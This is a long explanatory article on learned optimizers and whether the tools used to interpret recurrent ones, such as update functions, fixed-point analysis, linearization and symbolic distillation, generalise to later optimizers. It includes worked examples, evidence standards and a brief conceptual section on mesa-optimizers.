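# Whether tools for interpreting one learned optimizer carry over to later ones

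## Learned optimizers and what it means to understand one

A learned optimizer is an algorithm that trains machine learning models and was itself produced by training. Most optimizers in everyday use are formulas that people devised for turning a model's errors into changes to its parameters. A learned optimizer replaces some or all of that formula with a small neural network, which was trained earlier and scored on how well it trained other models. The result can beat the standard formulas, at least on problems like the ones it was trained on, but nobody has written down how it works.

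In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020), Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues at Google analyzed how four such optimizers work. They wrote that their results "establish tools for interpreting future learned optimizers". Enough later systems now exist to test that claim.

### Ordinary optimizers

Training a model means lowering its loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The gradient g gives, for each parameter x, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

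x(k+1) = x(k) − α g(k)

Here k is the step number and α is the learning rate. The optimizer overshoots the minimum if α is too large and reaches it slowly if α is too small.

Most refinements add some memory. Momentum keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, the velocity v:

v(k+1) = β v(k) + g(k), and x(k+1) = x(k) − α v(k+1)

With β = 0.9 and a constant gradient, the velocity v grows to ten times the gradient, so the optimizer takes long steps on steady slopes. Gradients that keep flipping sign mostly cancel. The numbers an optimizer carries from one step to the next, such as v, are called its optimizer state.

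RMSProp adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Geoff Hinton proposed it in an online lecture and never published it, according to *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016). It keeps a running average s of the squared gradient and divides by the square root:

s(k+1) = β s(k) + (1 − β) g(k)², and x(k+1) = x(k) − α g(k) / √s(k+1)

A parameter whose gradients are consistently a hundred times larger than another's then moves at about the same pace. (Practical versions add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.)

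Adam combines the two ideas. It keeps a running average m of the gradient as well as the average s of its square, and moves by −α m′/√s′. The primes mark a correction that *Adam* (2014) introduced because both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early on. After one step with a decay rate of 0.9, m is a tenth of the gradient, so the correction divides it by 0.1.

Gradient clipping limits the effect of very large gradients, so that one extreme value cannot move the parameters too far. A learning rate schedule changes α during training. Usually α decays, but *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning* (2023) also describes the common warm-up, in which α starts very small and rises before it decays.

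### A learned optimizer in two equations

With a little bookkeeping, all of these fit one template, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues took as their definition of an optimizer:

h(k+1) = F(h(k), g(k))

x(k+1) = x(k) + w·h(k+1)

The vector h is the optimizer state, F updates it from the latest gradient, and the weights w turn it into a change in the parameter. For momentum, h is a single number, F(h, g) is βh + g, and w is −α. In a learned optimizer, F is a neural network, and training sets both the network's parameters and w.

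The 2020 optimizers used a recurrent network for F, which processes a sequence one item at a time and passes a vector of numbers from each step to the next. That vector was the optimizer state. The network's only input was the gradient of a single parameter, and it ran separately for every parameter of the model being trained. The largest model in the study had 82,250 parameters, so the optimizer ran as 82,250 copies of one small network, each with its own state.

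### Meta-training

Two nested loops produce such an optimizer. In the inner loop, the current version of the optimizer trains some model for a fixed number of steps, T. The outer loop then adjusts the optimizer's own parameters, usually written φ, so that the next inner run goes better. What the outer loop minimizes is typically the average loss over the whole inner run,

(1/T) [L(x(0)) + L(x(1)) + … + L(x(T−1))],

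averaged again over many training problems. The whole procedure is meta-training.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues set T to 200. They computed the gradient of the average loss with respect to φ by backpropagating through all 200 steps, and averaged it over 32 inner runs. They then used Adam to update φ, repeating the process 5,000 times. Training one optimizer therefore took 160,000 short training runs.

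Tracing derivatives back through long runs works badly because errors accumulate and the estimate becomes noisy. Later groups mostly use evolution strategies, which add random nudges to φ, run the inner loop with each nudged version, and shift φ towards the nudges that lowered the loss. A variant called Persistent Evolution Strategies keeps track of earlier nudges so that it can update φ after short segments of the inner run, without waiting for the whole run to finish.

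The hard part is getting the optimizer to work on problems outside its meta-training, which *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) calls meta-generalization. Google used a large amount of compute for its optimizer VeLO, 4,000 months on specialized chips. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained an optimizer for only 4.5 GPU-hours, on four image-classification tasks with 8×8-pixel images. They left the step size for the user to tune, then used the optimizer to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports an optimizer that was meta-trained only on 160-step runs and still worked over 100,000 steps on new language tasks.

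Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) say in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that hand-designed optimizers remain the dominant choice in practice. Their improved version of Celo2 beat a well-tuned AdamW, a close relative of Adam, on every task they tried, but it lost to Muon, a newer hand-designed method, on the 1.3-billion-parameter language model.

The change in design matters more for reusing the 2020 tools than the change in performance. VeLO and Celo2 both build on a tiny network without recurrence, which originally had 197 weights and took 39 inputs for each parameter. Those inputs include momentum at three decay rates, whereas the 2020 optimizers had to learn momentum through training. Celo2 processes the whole matrix of proposed changes after the network has run, so the change to one parameter also depends on the gradients of other parameters in the matrix.

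### Optimization inside a trained network

"Learned optimizer" also has a wider sense. Training can in principle produce a network that solves its task by running its own optimization process, even though nobody asked for one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for such a network. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents.

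Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself runs no search. An accurate image classifier is generally not an optimizer either. A network would be an optimizer if it predicted the outcomes of several plans and picked the most promising one.

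Hubinger and colleagues set aside the products of meta-training, where optimization is the assigned task. Researchers studying a learned optimizer in this strict sense know from the start that it optimizes, they chose the loss, and they can record every gradient it receives, whereas for a suspected mesa-optimizer they have to find out whether it searches at all, and for what.

Behaviour in training may not show which goal an agent has learned. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. It would earn the same score whether it had learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behaviour would reveal the difference only in a maze with blue doors and red clutter.

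In 2019 this was speculation, as Hubinger and colleagues said, and the nearest examples they could name were a few reinforcement-learning systems. Researchers have since found better candidates. Some are game-playing networks that seem to plan. Others are transformers, whose attention layers let each position in a sequence draw information from other positions. Transformers can fit new data from examples in their prompt without changing their weights.

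### Probes and interventions

Researchers study these networks mainly with probes and causal interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a quantity, such as the position of a piece on a board, from a network's internal activations. In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation while the network runs and record the effect on the output.

Results from probes and interventions are easy to over-interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can carry information it never uses, so a successful probe does not show that the information plays any part in the computation. An intervention can show that the network depends on a component without showing what the component does.

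The rest of the system may also react to the damage. In an example Hu and colleagues take from zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage there recover. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would probably overestimate the region's importance. Transformers pose the same problem, because later components partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head. Hu and colleagues recommend naming the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting which quantities should change under an intervention and which should stay the same.

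### The claim, split into three questions

Maheswaranathan and colleagues mainly used two other tools. One is the update function, the curve that gives the parameter change for each possible gradient with the optimizer state held fixed. The size of its slope at zero gradient is the effective learning rate. Gradient descent gives a straight line, clipping flattens the ends, momentum shifts the curve up or down, and RMSProp changes its slope.

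The other tool is linearization. It starts from a fixed point, a state that does not change while the input is constant, and replaces the network's behaviour near that point with the closest linear approximation. Using these tools, the group reported finding momentum, clipping, schedules and learning rate adaptation. It recommended the methods for future optimizers and for "meta-learned algorithms more generally".

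For any later system that claim breaks into three questions:

1. Can researchers run the method on it at all?
2. Does the method find the same mechanisms?
3. Does the resulting explanation survive tests that do not rely on the method that produced it?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, anyone can plot an update function for Celo2, but they must first decide which of its other inputs and the neighbouring gradients to hold constant, and the curve may change with that choice.

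The second question is easy to get wrong because linearization will find something resembling momentum more or less whatever the network does. The 2020 paper shows algebraically that, near a fixed point, any optimizer of the h-and-F form reduces to a sum of momentum-like terms, one for each dimension of the state. The paper's substantive findings were that the optimizers' states settled near such points, and that on some tasks one or two terms accounted for nearly all of the update. Hu and colleagues note more generally that a result always depends partly on how someone measured it.

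### Five kinds of evidence

The third question needs some idea of what a test could be. Five kinds of evidence come up again and again:

- The explanation describes behaviour. In one of the 2020 optimizers the states followed different paths for different layers of the model in training, a pattern that Maheswaranathan and colleagues labelled "correlative, not causal".
- Interventions confirm it. Hu and colleagues cite work on units in a neural network that respond to recognizable concepts, where manipulating the units changed what the network did.
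- A simpler replacement built from it performs as well. Maheswaranathan and colleagues extracted a single momentum term from one optimizer, ran it alone, and matched the full network almost exactly.
- It predicts behaviour in untried conditions. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, looked at attention patterns on familiar inputs and forecast which rule each of hundreds of small transformers would follow on unfamiliar ones.
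- It supports a proved bound. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses an understanding of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers to shorten proofs of their minimum accuracy.

These kinds of understanding do not strictly build on one another. Li and colleagues made good forecasts from attention patterns, but when they disabled those patterns, some turned out to suppress the rule they predicted, so the obvious causal explanation was wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) instead first identifies internal features that causally contribute to correct answers, then uses them to predict whether a model will be right on unfamiliar inputs.

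If a simple rule performs as well as the learned optimizer it replaces, the rule is enough for the problems tested. The one-term optimizer came from linear regression, where the loss surface is unusually well behaved, and two rules that agree there could behave differently on a neural network.

Proofs are the strictest test of an explanation. In the scheme that *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, a checking program takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed worst-case performance. A faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee for less computation, so the guarantee also measures the explanation's quality. So far the method has been limited in scale. *Compact Proofs* covers one-layer transformers on a toy task, and says a key obstacle is that small errors without usable structure accumulate through the proof.

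Researchers also disagree about what makes an explanation good, and they have more than one explanation even for small networks that learned modular addition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says an explanation should track the computation the model actually uses, be simple enough for a person to inspect, and hold beyond the examples that suggested it. These demands conflict because a complete explanation may include redundant parts, while a minimal one may leave out something that matters only on rare inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods, including probing, on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and finds that none meets all three criteria.

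## Four small recurrent optimizers taken apart

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks. They wanted tasks that finish in relatively few steps, because meta-training repeats each one many thousands of times, and they wanted loss surfaces that differ from one another:

- Linear regression: minimize ½‖Ax − b‖² over five parameters, with a new random A and b for each problem. The curvature of such a surface is the same everywhere, and much of optimization theory concerns this case.
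- The Rosenbrock function, f(x, y) = (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)². This standard test has a single minimum at (1, 1), inside a curved valley with steep sides. Only the starting point changes from problem to problem.
- Two moons: train a network with 8,577 parameters to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Only the network's initial weights change.
- MNIST: train an image classifier with 82,250 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. Each gradient comes from a batch of 100 images, so it is noisy, whereas the other three tasks supply exact gradients.

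The optimizers were gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks in which learned gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step. For comparison, the group tuned momentum, RMSProp and Adam separately on every task, choosing among 2,500 settings drawn at random from a grid.

All four learned optimizers had a lower average loss over a run than any of the three baselines. Meta-training had minimized this average, which favors early progress because losses are largest at the start. On linear regression, tuned momentum was still lowering the loss late in the run, but the learned optimizer had a lower average because its loss was lower earlier.

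The paper dissects only the best optimizer for each task, and none of the four had to work on any task but its own.

### Plotting the update function

To plot an update function, stop the optimizer partway through a run and copy its state h. Then feed that state a range of gradients, one at a time, and compute the parameter change for each:

Δx = w·F(h, g)

Repeating this with a state from another moment in the run gives a second curve to compare with the first. A shift up or down indicates momentum, and a change of slope indicates a different effective learning rate. The group measured the slope at zero gradient because the curves were straight in the middle and levelled off towards the ends.

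These optimizers take a single number as input, so one curve shows everything an optimizer could do next from a given state. The curve doesn't show how the optimizer reached that state or where it will go afterwards, so the group needed fixed points to study that.

### Finding fixed points

The method comes from neuroscience. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, used it to work out how trained recurrent networks perform simple memory tasks. Applied to an optimizer, it goes like this:

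1. Hold the input at one value g*, usually zero.
2. Take a state h that the optimizer passed through in a real run.
3. Leave the network alone and adjust h to minimize ½‖F(h, g*) − h‖², which is half the squared distance that the state would move in one step.
4. Start again from many other states, because different starting states can lead to different fixed points.

If the minimum is zero, h is a fixed point. If it is small but not zero, the state still drifts, perhaps too slowly to matter within a run. Sussillo and Barak call such a state a slow point and found that it is usually as useful as a fixed point.

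Running the network with constant input until it settles finds only stable fixed points. Neither this method nor running the dynamics backwards finds saddles, which attract the state from most directions and repel it along a few.

When g* = 0, a stable fixed point is a state the optimizer settles into once training has converged and the gradients have vanished.

The next step is to linearize around the fixed points. Close to a fixed point, a linear term dominates the change in the state, so a linear approximation is good, but it gets worse further away. A researcher therefore also has to check that the state spends its time near the points found, since the minimization can find fixed points that no training run visits.

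### Why eigenvalues behave like momentum

Write h* for the fixed point. Close to it, and for small gradients,

h(k+1) − h* ≈ J (h(k) − h*) + b g(k)

The Jacobian matrix J contains the sensitivity of each component of the new state to each component of the old one. The vector b contains the new state's sensitivity to the gradient, component by component.

J generally mixes all the components together. Its eigenvectors are the directions that J only stretches or shrinks, each by a factor called the eigenvalue. Measuring the state's displacement along those directions removes the mixing, leaving a separate equation for each direction j:

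vⱼ(k+1) = βⱼ vⱼ(k) + aⱼ g(k)

Here βⱼ is the eigenvalue and aⱼ measures how strongly the gradient pushes in that direction. The equation has the same form as the velocity equation for momentum. The output weights w multiply vⱼ by a number cⱼ and add the result to the parameter, so direction j, or mode j, contributes momentum with timescale βⱼ and learning rate −aⱼcⱼ. The update also includes a constant, w·h*, which has to be about zero or the parameters would keep drifting after training converged.

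(One line of the derivation in the paper's appendix has a plus sign where the line before it requires a minus. The slip affects only the constant.)

Substituting the equation into itself shows why an eigenvalue is a memory length:

vⱼ(k+1) = aⱼ [g(k) + βⱼ g(k−1) + βⱼ² g(k−2) + …]

With an eigenvalue of 0.9, the influence of a gradient halves about every 6.6 steps. With 0.99, halving takes 69 steps, and with 0.1 the gradient has practically disappeared after two. Eigenvalues can also be complex. They then come in pairs, and the memory oscillates as it fades. The group used the eigenvalue's magnitude as the timescale.

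A state with N units gives N such modes. Researchers had already designed an optimizer with several momentum timescales, known as aggregated momentum.

In the linearized system, the slope of the update function is w·b for every state and gradient. A linearization at one point can therefore represent momentum, but not clipping or a changing learning rate. To find those, the group had to plot the nonlinear update function at different states.

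### A one-unit optimizer worked by hand

An optimizer with a single unit is small enough to check with a calculator. Let

F(h, g) = tanh(0.9h + 0.5g), with w = −0.02

The function tanh is close to a straight line of slope 1 near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. With zero gradient, the only fixed point is h = 0.

For small h and g, the tanh makes almost no difference, so h(k+1) ≈ 0.9h(k) + 0.5g(k). Define v as 2h to get the standard form:

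v(k+1) ≈ 0.9v(k) + g(k), and Δx ≈ −0.01 v(k+1)

This is momentum with timescale 0.9 and learning rate 0.01.

If h starts at 0 and the gradient is 4, the linear formula gives a change of −0.04. But tanh(2) is only 0.964, so the optimizer softly clips the gradient and the actual change is −0.019.

Steady positive gradients would push the state towards h = 1. From that state, the parameter still moves by −0.014 at zero gradient, which is the momentum offset. The update function is also flatter than before, because the tanh is levelling off. Its slope is 0.01 × (1 − tanh²(0.9)), so the effective learning rate has fallen from 0.01 to about 0.005.

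The same example has fixed points for non-zero gradients. When the gradient is held at 0.1, the state settles at h = 0.35 and the effective learning rate is 0.0091. At a gradient of 1, h settles at 0.85 and the rate is 0.0058, and at a gradient of 4, h settles at 0.99 and the rate is 0.0049. Larger steady gradients therefore lower the learning rate, as they would in RMSProp. But RMSProp divides by the size of the gradient, so its rate can shrink without limit, whereas this optimizer's rate cannot fall below 0.0048 because h never exceeds 1.

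So one tanh produces momentum, clipping and learning rate adaptation, and removing any one of them from the formula would change the others. The word "mechanism" can suggest a separate part for each behaviour. The trained optimizers have many more units and might have such parts, but finding all these behaviours in a network doesn't show that separate parts produce them.

### The mechanisms in the trained optimizers

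**Momentum.** The optimizer state converged to the same fixed point on all three test problems (linear regression, Rosenbrock and two moons). The spread of the states across problems and parameters shrank to zero as training went on. Linearization requires this convergence, and the measurement confirmed it at least for the later part of a run.

Around that fixed point, the dynamics were organized along a line. Moving the state along this line shifted the update function up or down, as velocity does in ordinary momentum. The eigenvalues were consistent with this. Although more modes could have mattered mathematically, one or two accounted for the dynamics on each of the three tasks, and a single mode clearly dominated on Rosenbrock.

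**Gradient clipping.** The update functions levelled off for large gradients, at roughly the same threshold whatever the optimizer's state. How often an optimizer clipped depended on its task. *Appendix for Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* plots each update function above a histogram of the gradients the optimizer encountered. The linear regression optimizer hardly clipped at all, because nearly all its gradients fell on the straight part of the curve. On Rosenbrock, a small but significant share fell on the flat part.

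The Rosenbrock function's slope in the x direction is −2 at (0, 0), on the floor of the valley, but about −4,000 at (−2, −1), a corner of the region where runs begin. A learning rate large enough to make progress along the valley would throw the parameters far away if they started in that corner. The group suggested that clipping perhaps lets the optimizer keep a high rate in the valley without this danger.

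**Learning rate schedules.** A zero gradient should leave the parameter unchanged, but the optimizer state can still change in directions that the output weights ignore. The one-unit optimizer has no such direction, since any change in h also moves the parameter, but a second unit can provide one. Suppose a number s starts at 1, shrinks by 5% at every step, and has no direct effect on the parameter, but the gradient is multiplied by (1 − s) before it reaches the tanh. Then s is effectively a clock that warms up the learning rate from zero to half its full value in about 14 steps, even without a gradient.

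To look for built-in learning-rate schedules, the group ran each optimizer for 200 steps with only zeros as input and measured the effective learning rate at every step. For the linear regression and MNIST optimizers, the rate rose and then fell, as in a warm-up followed by a decay. The Rosenbrock and two-moons optimizers had no clear schedule.

These curves show what happens when gradients are zero from the first step, which never occurs in training. In a real run, the clock and the response to gradients act on the same state at the same time, so the learning rate may follow a different path.

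To study learning rate adaptation, the group searched for fixed points again, this time holding the gradient at various non-zero values. On the first three tasks, these points formed an S-shaped curve. Large positive gradients pull the state along one arm of the S, and large negative gradients along the other. The update function gets shallower towards the end of either arm, as it does in the one-unit optimizer when h approaches 1.

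The result resembles RMSProp, which also takes relatively smaller steps after a series of large gradients. But these optimizers contain no division, and no one has identified a running average of squared gradients in them, so the group counted the mechanism as new.

Holding the gradient constant is as artificial as holding it at zero. In practice, the gradient changes before the state reaches the corresponding fixed point, so the speed of approach also matters. According to the appendix, the network can presumably tune this speed.

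The lowest learning rates along the S-curve seemed to match the best learning rate for tuned momentum, which may help explain why the learned optimizers did better than momentum. The group hypothesized that momentum's single rate must be low enough to handle an occasional large gradient, while the learned optimizer drops to that rate only when large gradients arrive and uses a higher one otherwise. They said this "presumably partially" explains the improvement. Switching off the adaptation and measuring how much of the advantage disappeared would have tested this directly.

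The four optimizers were tuned to very different scales. The appendix plots effective learning rates on an axis that runs to 15 for linear regression and to 0.003 for Rosenbrock. Gradients reach about 1,000 on Rosenbrock but only about 0.01 on MNIST. An optimizer whose clipping threshold suits one task would be useless on another. The group took this as a hint of how learned optimizers adapt to their training tasks in ways that keep them from working on others.

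### An optimizer that had rediscovered momentum

While training optimizers for linear regression, the group came across one that performed exactly as well as tuned momentum, and they analyzed it separately.

Nearly all of the variation in the optimizer's state lay along one direction, and moving the state along it shifted the update function exactly as changing the velocity would in momentum. One eigenvalue stood apart from the rest. Its timescale and learning rate matched the best settings for ordinary momentum, which can be derived analytically for this task.

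For a single quadratic loss, the textbook formula for the best timescale is β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))², where κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. This gives 0.67 at κ = 100 and 0.88 at κ = 1,000, so the optimizer needs a longer memory when the curvatures differ more. The group followed the top mode through 5,000 updates of meta-training and watched its timescale and learning rate move towards the values predicted by theory, although the optimizer was given neither the formula nor any information about curvature.

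This was the optimizer that the group could replace with a single momentum term, and the replacement is the paper's strongest evidence. The explanation correctly predicted that everything outside one mode was dispensable. It also separated the method, momentum, from the particular settings, which someone could now change by hand for a different set of problems.

However, this optimizer performed no better than momentum. With more meta-training it began to outperform momentum, but the clean one-mode account describes the stage before that. The paper reports no similar replacement for any of the optimizers that beat the baselines, so the test succeeded on a learned optimizer that had no new behavior to explain.

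### Where MNIST did not fit

The first test of the claim about future optimizers was in the paper itself. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had already made the claim in a 2020 workshop version, whose abstract describes three tasks. The version published in 2021 has four. The added task was presumably MNIST, since the appendix repeatedly groups the other three together and treats MNIST as the exception.

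Both tools ran on the MNIST optimizer without trouble. What they found was different in several ways.

With zero gradient, the MNIST optimizer had a line of approximate fixed points rather than a single one, and the states for different parameters came to rest at different places on it. The effective learning rate varied widely along the line, which gives the optimizer another way to adapt learning rates, different from the S-curve. On the first three tasks, the state returns to the same point after large gradients stop, so the learning rate recovers. On MNIST, the state can stay where it is on the line, and the parameter then keeps its own learning rate.

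A line of fixed points also complicates the momentum account. Moving along such a line corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1, since a displaced state neither returns nor runs away. Moving the state in that direction mainly changed the slope of the update function's curve, although the eigenvalue alone would suggest a momentum term that never decays. Several other modes shifted the curve up and down, and the group interpreted them as momentum with multiple timescales. No single mode dominated, so there was no obvious candidate for the kind of replacement that had worked on linear regression.

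The update function also turned back for large gradients instead of levelling off, so that beyond a certain size a larger gradient produced a smaller step. The group trained several MNIST optimizers from different random starting points and found the same shape each time, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. According to the appendix, the benefit, "if any", "remains a mystery". One guess is that very large gradients on MNIST tend to be noise from an unlucky batch and are best ignored, but the paper does not test that or any other explanation.

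In this same optimizer, the states for different layers and types of parameter took different paths during training, a finding the group called correlative. The optimizer has no input that identifies a parameter's layer, so the difference must come from the gradients, whose typical size and variability differ between layers.

Recognizing layers by their gradients and giving each a suitable learning rate would be a sophisticated ability for a network that sees one number at a time. The group suspected that the line of fixed points was responsible for it. But the states of different layers would also separate if their different paths were only a side effect of different gradients and did nothing for performance. Testing this would require pushing one layer's states to another part of the line during training and checking whether the loss got worse.

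It is hard to know which feature of the MNIST task caused this, because its optimizer differs from the others in three ways at once. The task has the largest model, the only convolutional one, and the only noisy gradients. Training the two-moons network on random batches would have been an easy way to isolate the effect of noise.

### Do other recurrent networks have the same fixed points?

The group had reason to expect fixed points to be informative, because Sussillo and Barak had successfully applied fixed-point analysis to three networks trained on deliberately simple tasks.

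One network had 1,000 units and had to remember three independent bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and sixteen were saddles that led from one memory to another. Sussillo and Barak checked the saddles' role by varying the strength of an input pulse. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until it crossed into the new memory. The last two fixed points had "no obvious utility", so even in this successful case some of the structure the method found remained unexplained.

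A second network produced sine waves at whatever frequency the input specified. Its state circled each fixed point at a distance, so linearization might easily have failed. Sussillo and Barak found that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one on all 51 trajectories, and that the eigenvalues gave the right frequencies.

The third network had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. It stored the two values on a sheet of slow points, a two-dimensional counterpart of the line in the MNIST optimizer. Sussillo and Barak replaced the whole network with a patchwork of linear systems, at each step using the system for the slow point nearest the current state. The patchwork reproduced the network's behaviour with a mean squared error of 0.0067 for storing the newest value and 0.074 for passing on the previous one. A similar patchwork might be the natural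 thing to try on the MNIST optimizer, because its learning rate depends on where the state is along the line.

Sussillo and Barak wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the technique would help with harder problems, and that the answer almost certainly depends on the task.

Results from three networks also don't show whether another network trained on the same task would have the same fixed points. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) investigated this on a much larger scale in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, using three similar tasks: the three-bit memory, the sine wave, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. For each task they trained 2,880 networks, covering four recurrent architectures, two activation functions, three sizes, four strengths of regularization and 30 random seeds.

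The patterns of activity varied a lot between architectures. By one standard measure of similarity, some trained networks were closer to untrained ones than to trained networks with a different activation function. The arrangement of the fixed points and the linear dynamics around them varied much less. In the three-bit task, for instance, networks of every architecture converged on very similar sets of memories with similar routes between them.

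In the adding-up task, however, the fixed points still differed somewhat between activation functions, although not strongly between architectures. The comparison method also requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with an unusual number, which makes the networks look a little more alike than they were. In the three-bit task, the discarded networks were less than 10% of the total.

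They also found that, in the adding-up task, plain recurrent networks stored the running total along one direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks spread it over many directions with eigenvalues near 1. GRUs are gated, so the MNIST optimizer's several momentum modes could partly reflect its architecture. The architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the optimizers for the other three tasks were also GRUs and used only one or two modes.

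These results give some support for reusing the tools on another recurrent optimizer trained for the same task, where a researcher could expect to find roughly the same fixed points. They give much less support for a new task, because the change to MNIST was enough to turn a point into a line, and none for architectures without recurrence, which the experiments didn't include. The 2020 study also has nothing close to 2,880 networks per task. It describes the best optimizer for each task, and the backward-sloping update function is the main finding it reports checking across several random seeds.

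### How the mechanisms combine

Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledged in their discussion that they "lack a holistic picture" of how a learned optimizer combines its mechanisms. The paper shows that momentum, clipping and adaptation are present in the optimizers that outperformed the baselines. It does not show how much each contributes, whether they depend on one another, or whether something else in the network also matters.

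The one-unit example suggests why this is difficult. Each tool holds something constant to measure something else. An update function holds the state fixed, a search for fixed points holds the gradient fixed, and a linearization ignores everything nonlinear. Nothing is held fixed during training, so a steady positive gradient builds up velocity and lowers the learning rate through the same change in the state. The two effects therefore can't simply be added together.

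A researcher could test whether the list of mechanisms is complete by writing an ordinary optimizer with the momentum, clipping threshold, schedule and adaptation that the group measured. If it trained models as well as the original, the list would be complete for that task, and any shortfall would show how much was missing. The group proposed a version of this as a next step. It would use symbolic regression, which searches for formulas that fit data, to distil a learned optimizer into a compact rule.

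## Learned optimizers rewritten as formulas

In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) recorded what trained optimizers did and searched for short formulas that would do the same, a procedure called symbolic distillation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had proposed roughly this as a next step. Symbolic distillation requires no fixed points and no access to the optimizer state, so researchers can try it on any optimizer they can run. Because the formula can replace the network in training, they can also check whether it leaves out anything important.

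### How to evolve an equation

The procedure has four steps:

1. Meta-train an optimizer network in the usual way.
2. Use it to train some models. At every step, record the gradients from the last 20 steps and the parameter change that the network produced.
3. Start from a population of random equations, alter them at random, keep the ones that best predict the recorded changes, and repeat.
4. Choose one equation from the survivors, which range from very short to very long.

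Researchers can also evolve update rules directly, but they have to train a model with each candidate to evaluate it. In symbolic distillation, a candidate only has to match recorded examples. Zheng and colleagues used 5,000 examples, and the search took five hours on one ordinary processor.

The equations could contain arithmetic, powers, roots, exponentials and several functions that limit large values, either gradually or with a cutoff. The group picked these because existing optimizers and neural networks use them, or because optimizers often limit large gradients. Clipping was therefore easy to express, but a mechanism nobody had thought of might have been difficult to represent with these functions.

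In the last step, a longer equation can fit the recorded data better, but it can also fit chance patterns in that data. Each equation gets a complexity score based on its operations and inputs. Zheng and colleagues tested formulas at three levels of complexity by using them to train ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, on a dataset with ten kinds of object. They chose a complexity of 100, with which the classifier reached 95.4% accuracy. It reached 93.5% with a complexity of 10 and 12% with a complexity of 200, which is barely better than guessing.

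### One equation, term by term

The paper's main example comes from an LSTM, another gated recurrent network, which the group meta-trained on small classifiers of handwritten digits. With g(t) for the gradient at step t, the formula is

Δx(t) = 0.013 e^(−0.835 asinh(t)) × [erfc( sinh(g(t)) + Σ cᵢ tanh(g(t−i)) ) − 1]

where the sum runs over the last 20 gradients, from i = 0 to 19.

The factor in front is a learning rate schedule. Since asinh(t) grows like the logarithm of t, the factor shrinks as a power of t, from 0.0062 at step 1 to 0.0011 at step 10 and 0.00016 at step 100.

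The function erfc(u) − 1 is close to −1.13u for small u and levels off at −1 and 1. Its sign makes the parameter move against the gradient. Because it levels off, it clips the whole update, so no parameter can move by more than 0.0011 at step 10.

Inside the brackets, sinh amplifies the current gradient. The group rescaled the inputs to a variance of 1, and on that scale sinh turns a gradient of 3 into about 10, enough to push the update to its limit unless the other terms cancel it. Past gradients go through tanh, which never exceeds 1. An unusually large gradient can therefore dominate the current step, but on later steps it has hardly more influence than a moderately large one.

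Zheng and colleagues labelled the sum "momentum", in quotation marks. The paper leaves out the values of the 20 coefficients, so a reader can't check whether they shrink by a constant factor, as they do in momentum.

The formula contains a schedule, clipping and something like momentum, all of which fixed-point analysis had found in other recurrent optimizers. The two methods are very different, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, but less so if the formula doesn't closely match the network.

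### Checks on optimizers with known formulas

The group tested whether the search could find the right formula by running it on hand-designed optimizers. They scored the results by R², the share of the variation in an optimizer's output that the formula accounts for. A perfect match scores 1, and a formula that always predicts the average scores 0.

On gradients from training ResNet-50, the search recovered gradient descent exactly, with an R² of 1.0. For momentum with β = 0.6, the R² was 0.97, and the recovered weights on the five latest gradients were 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12, compared with true weights of 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13. For Adam, the R² was 0.89. The recovered formula had the right overall shape, a weighted sum of gradients over the root of a sum of squares, but it also had spurious asinh terms.

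The paper's appendix reports weaker results on two smaller problems. The fits scored 0.83 and 0.85 for momentum, but only 0.25 and 0.31 for Adam. Zheng and colleagues still describe the fits as reliable, but the formulas for Adam miss more than two-thirds of the variation in its output, so they haven't recovered Adam.

The formulas have no optimizer state, so they have to replace Adam's running averages with a list of the last 20 gradients. When an average decays at a rate of 0.9, those gradients carry 88% of its weight, so the cut-off explains little of the poor result here. But Adam's usual decay rate for squared gradients is 0.999, and at that rate the last 20 carry only 2% of the weight.

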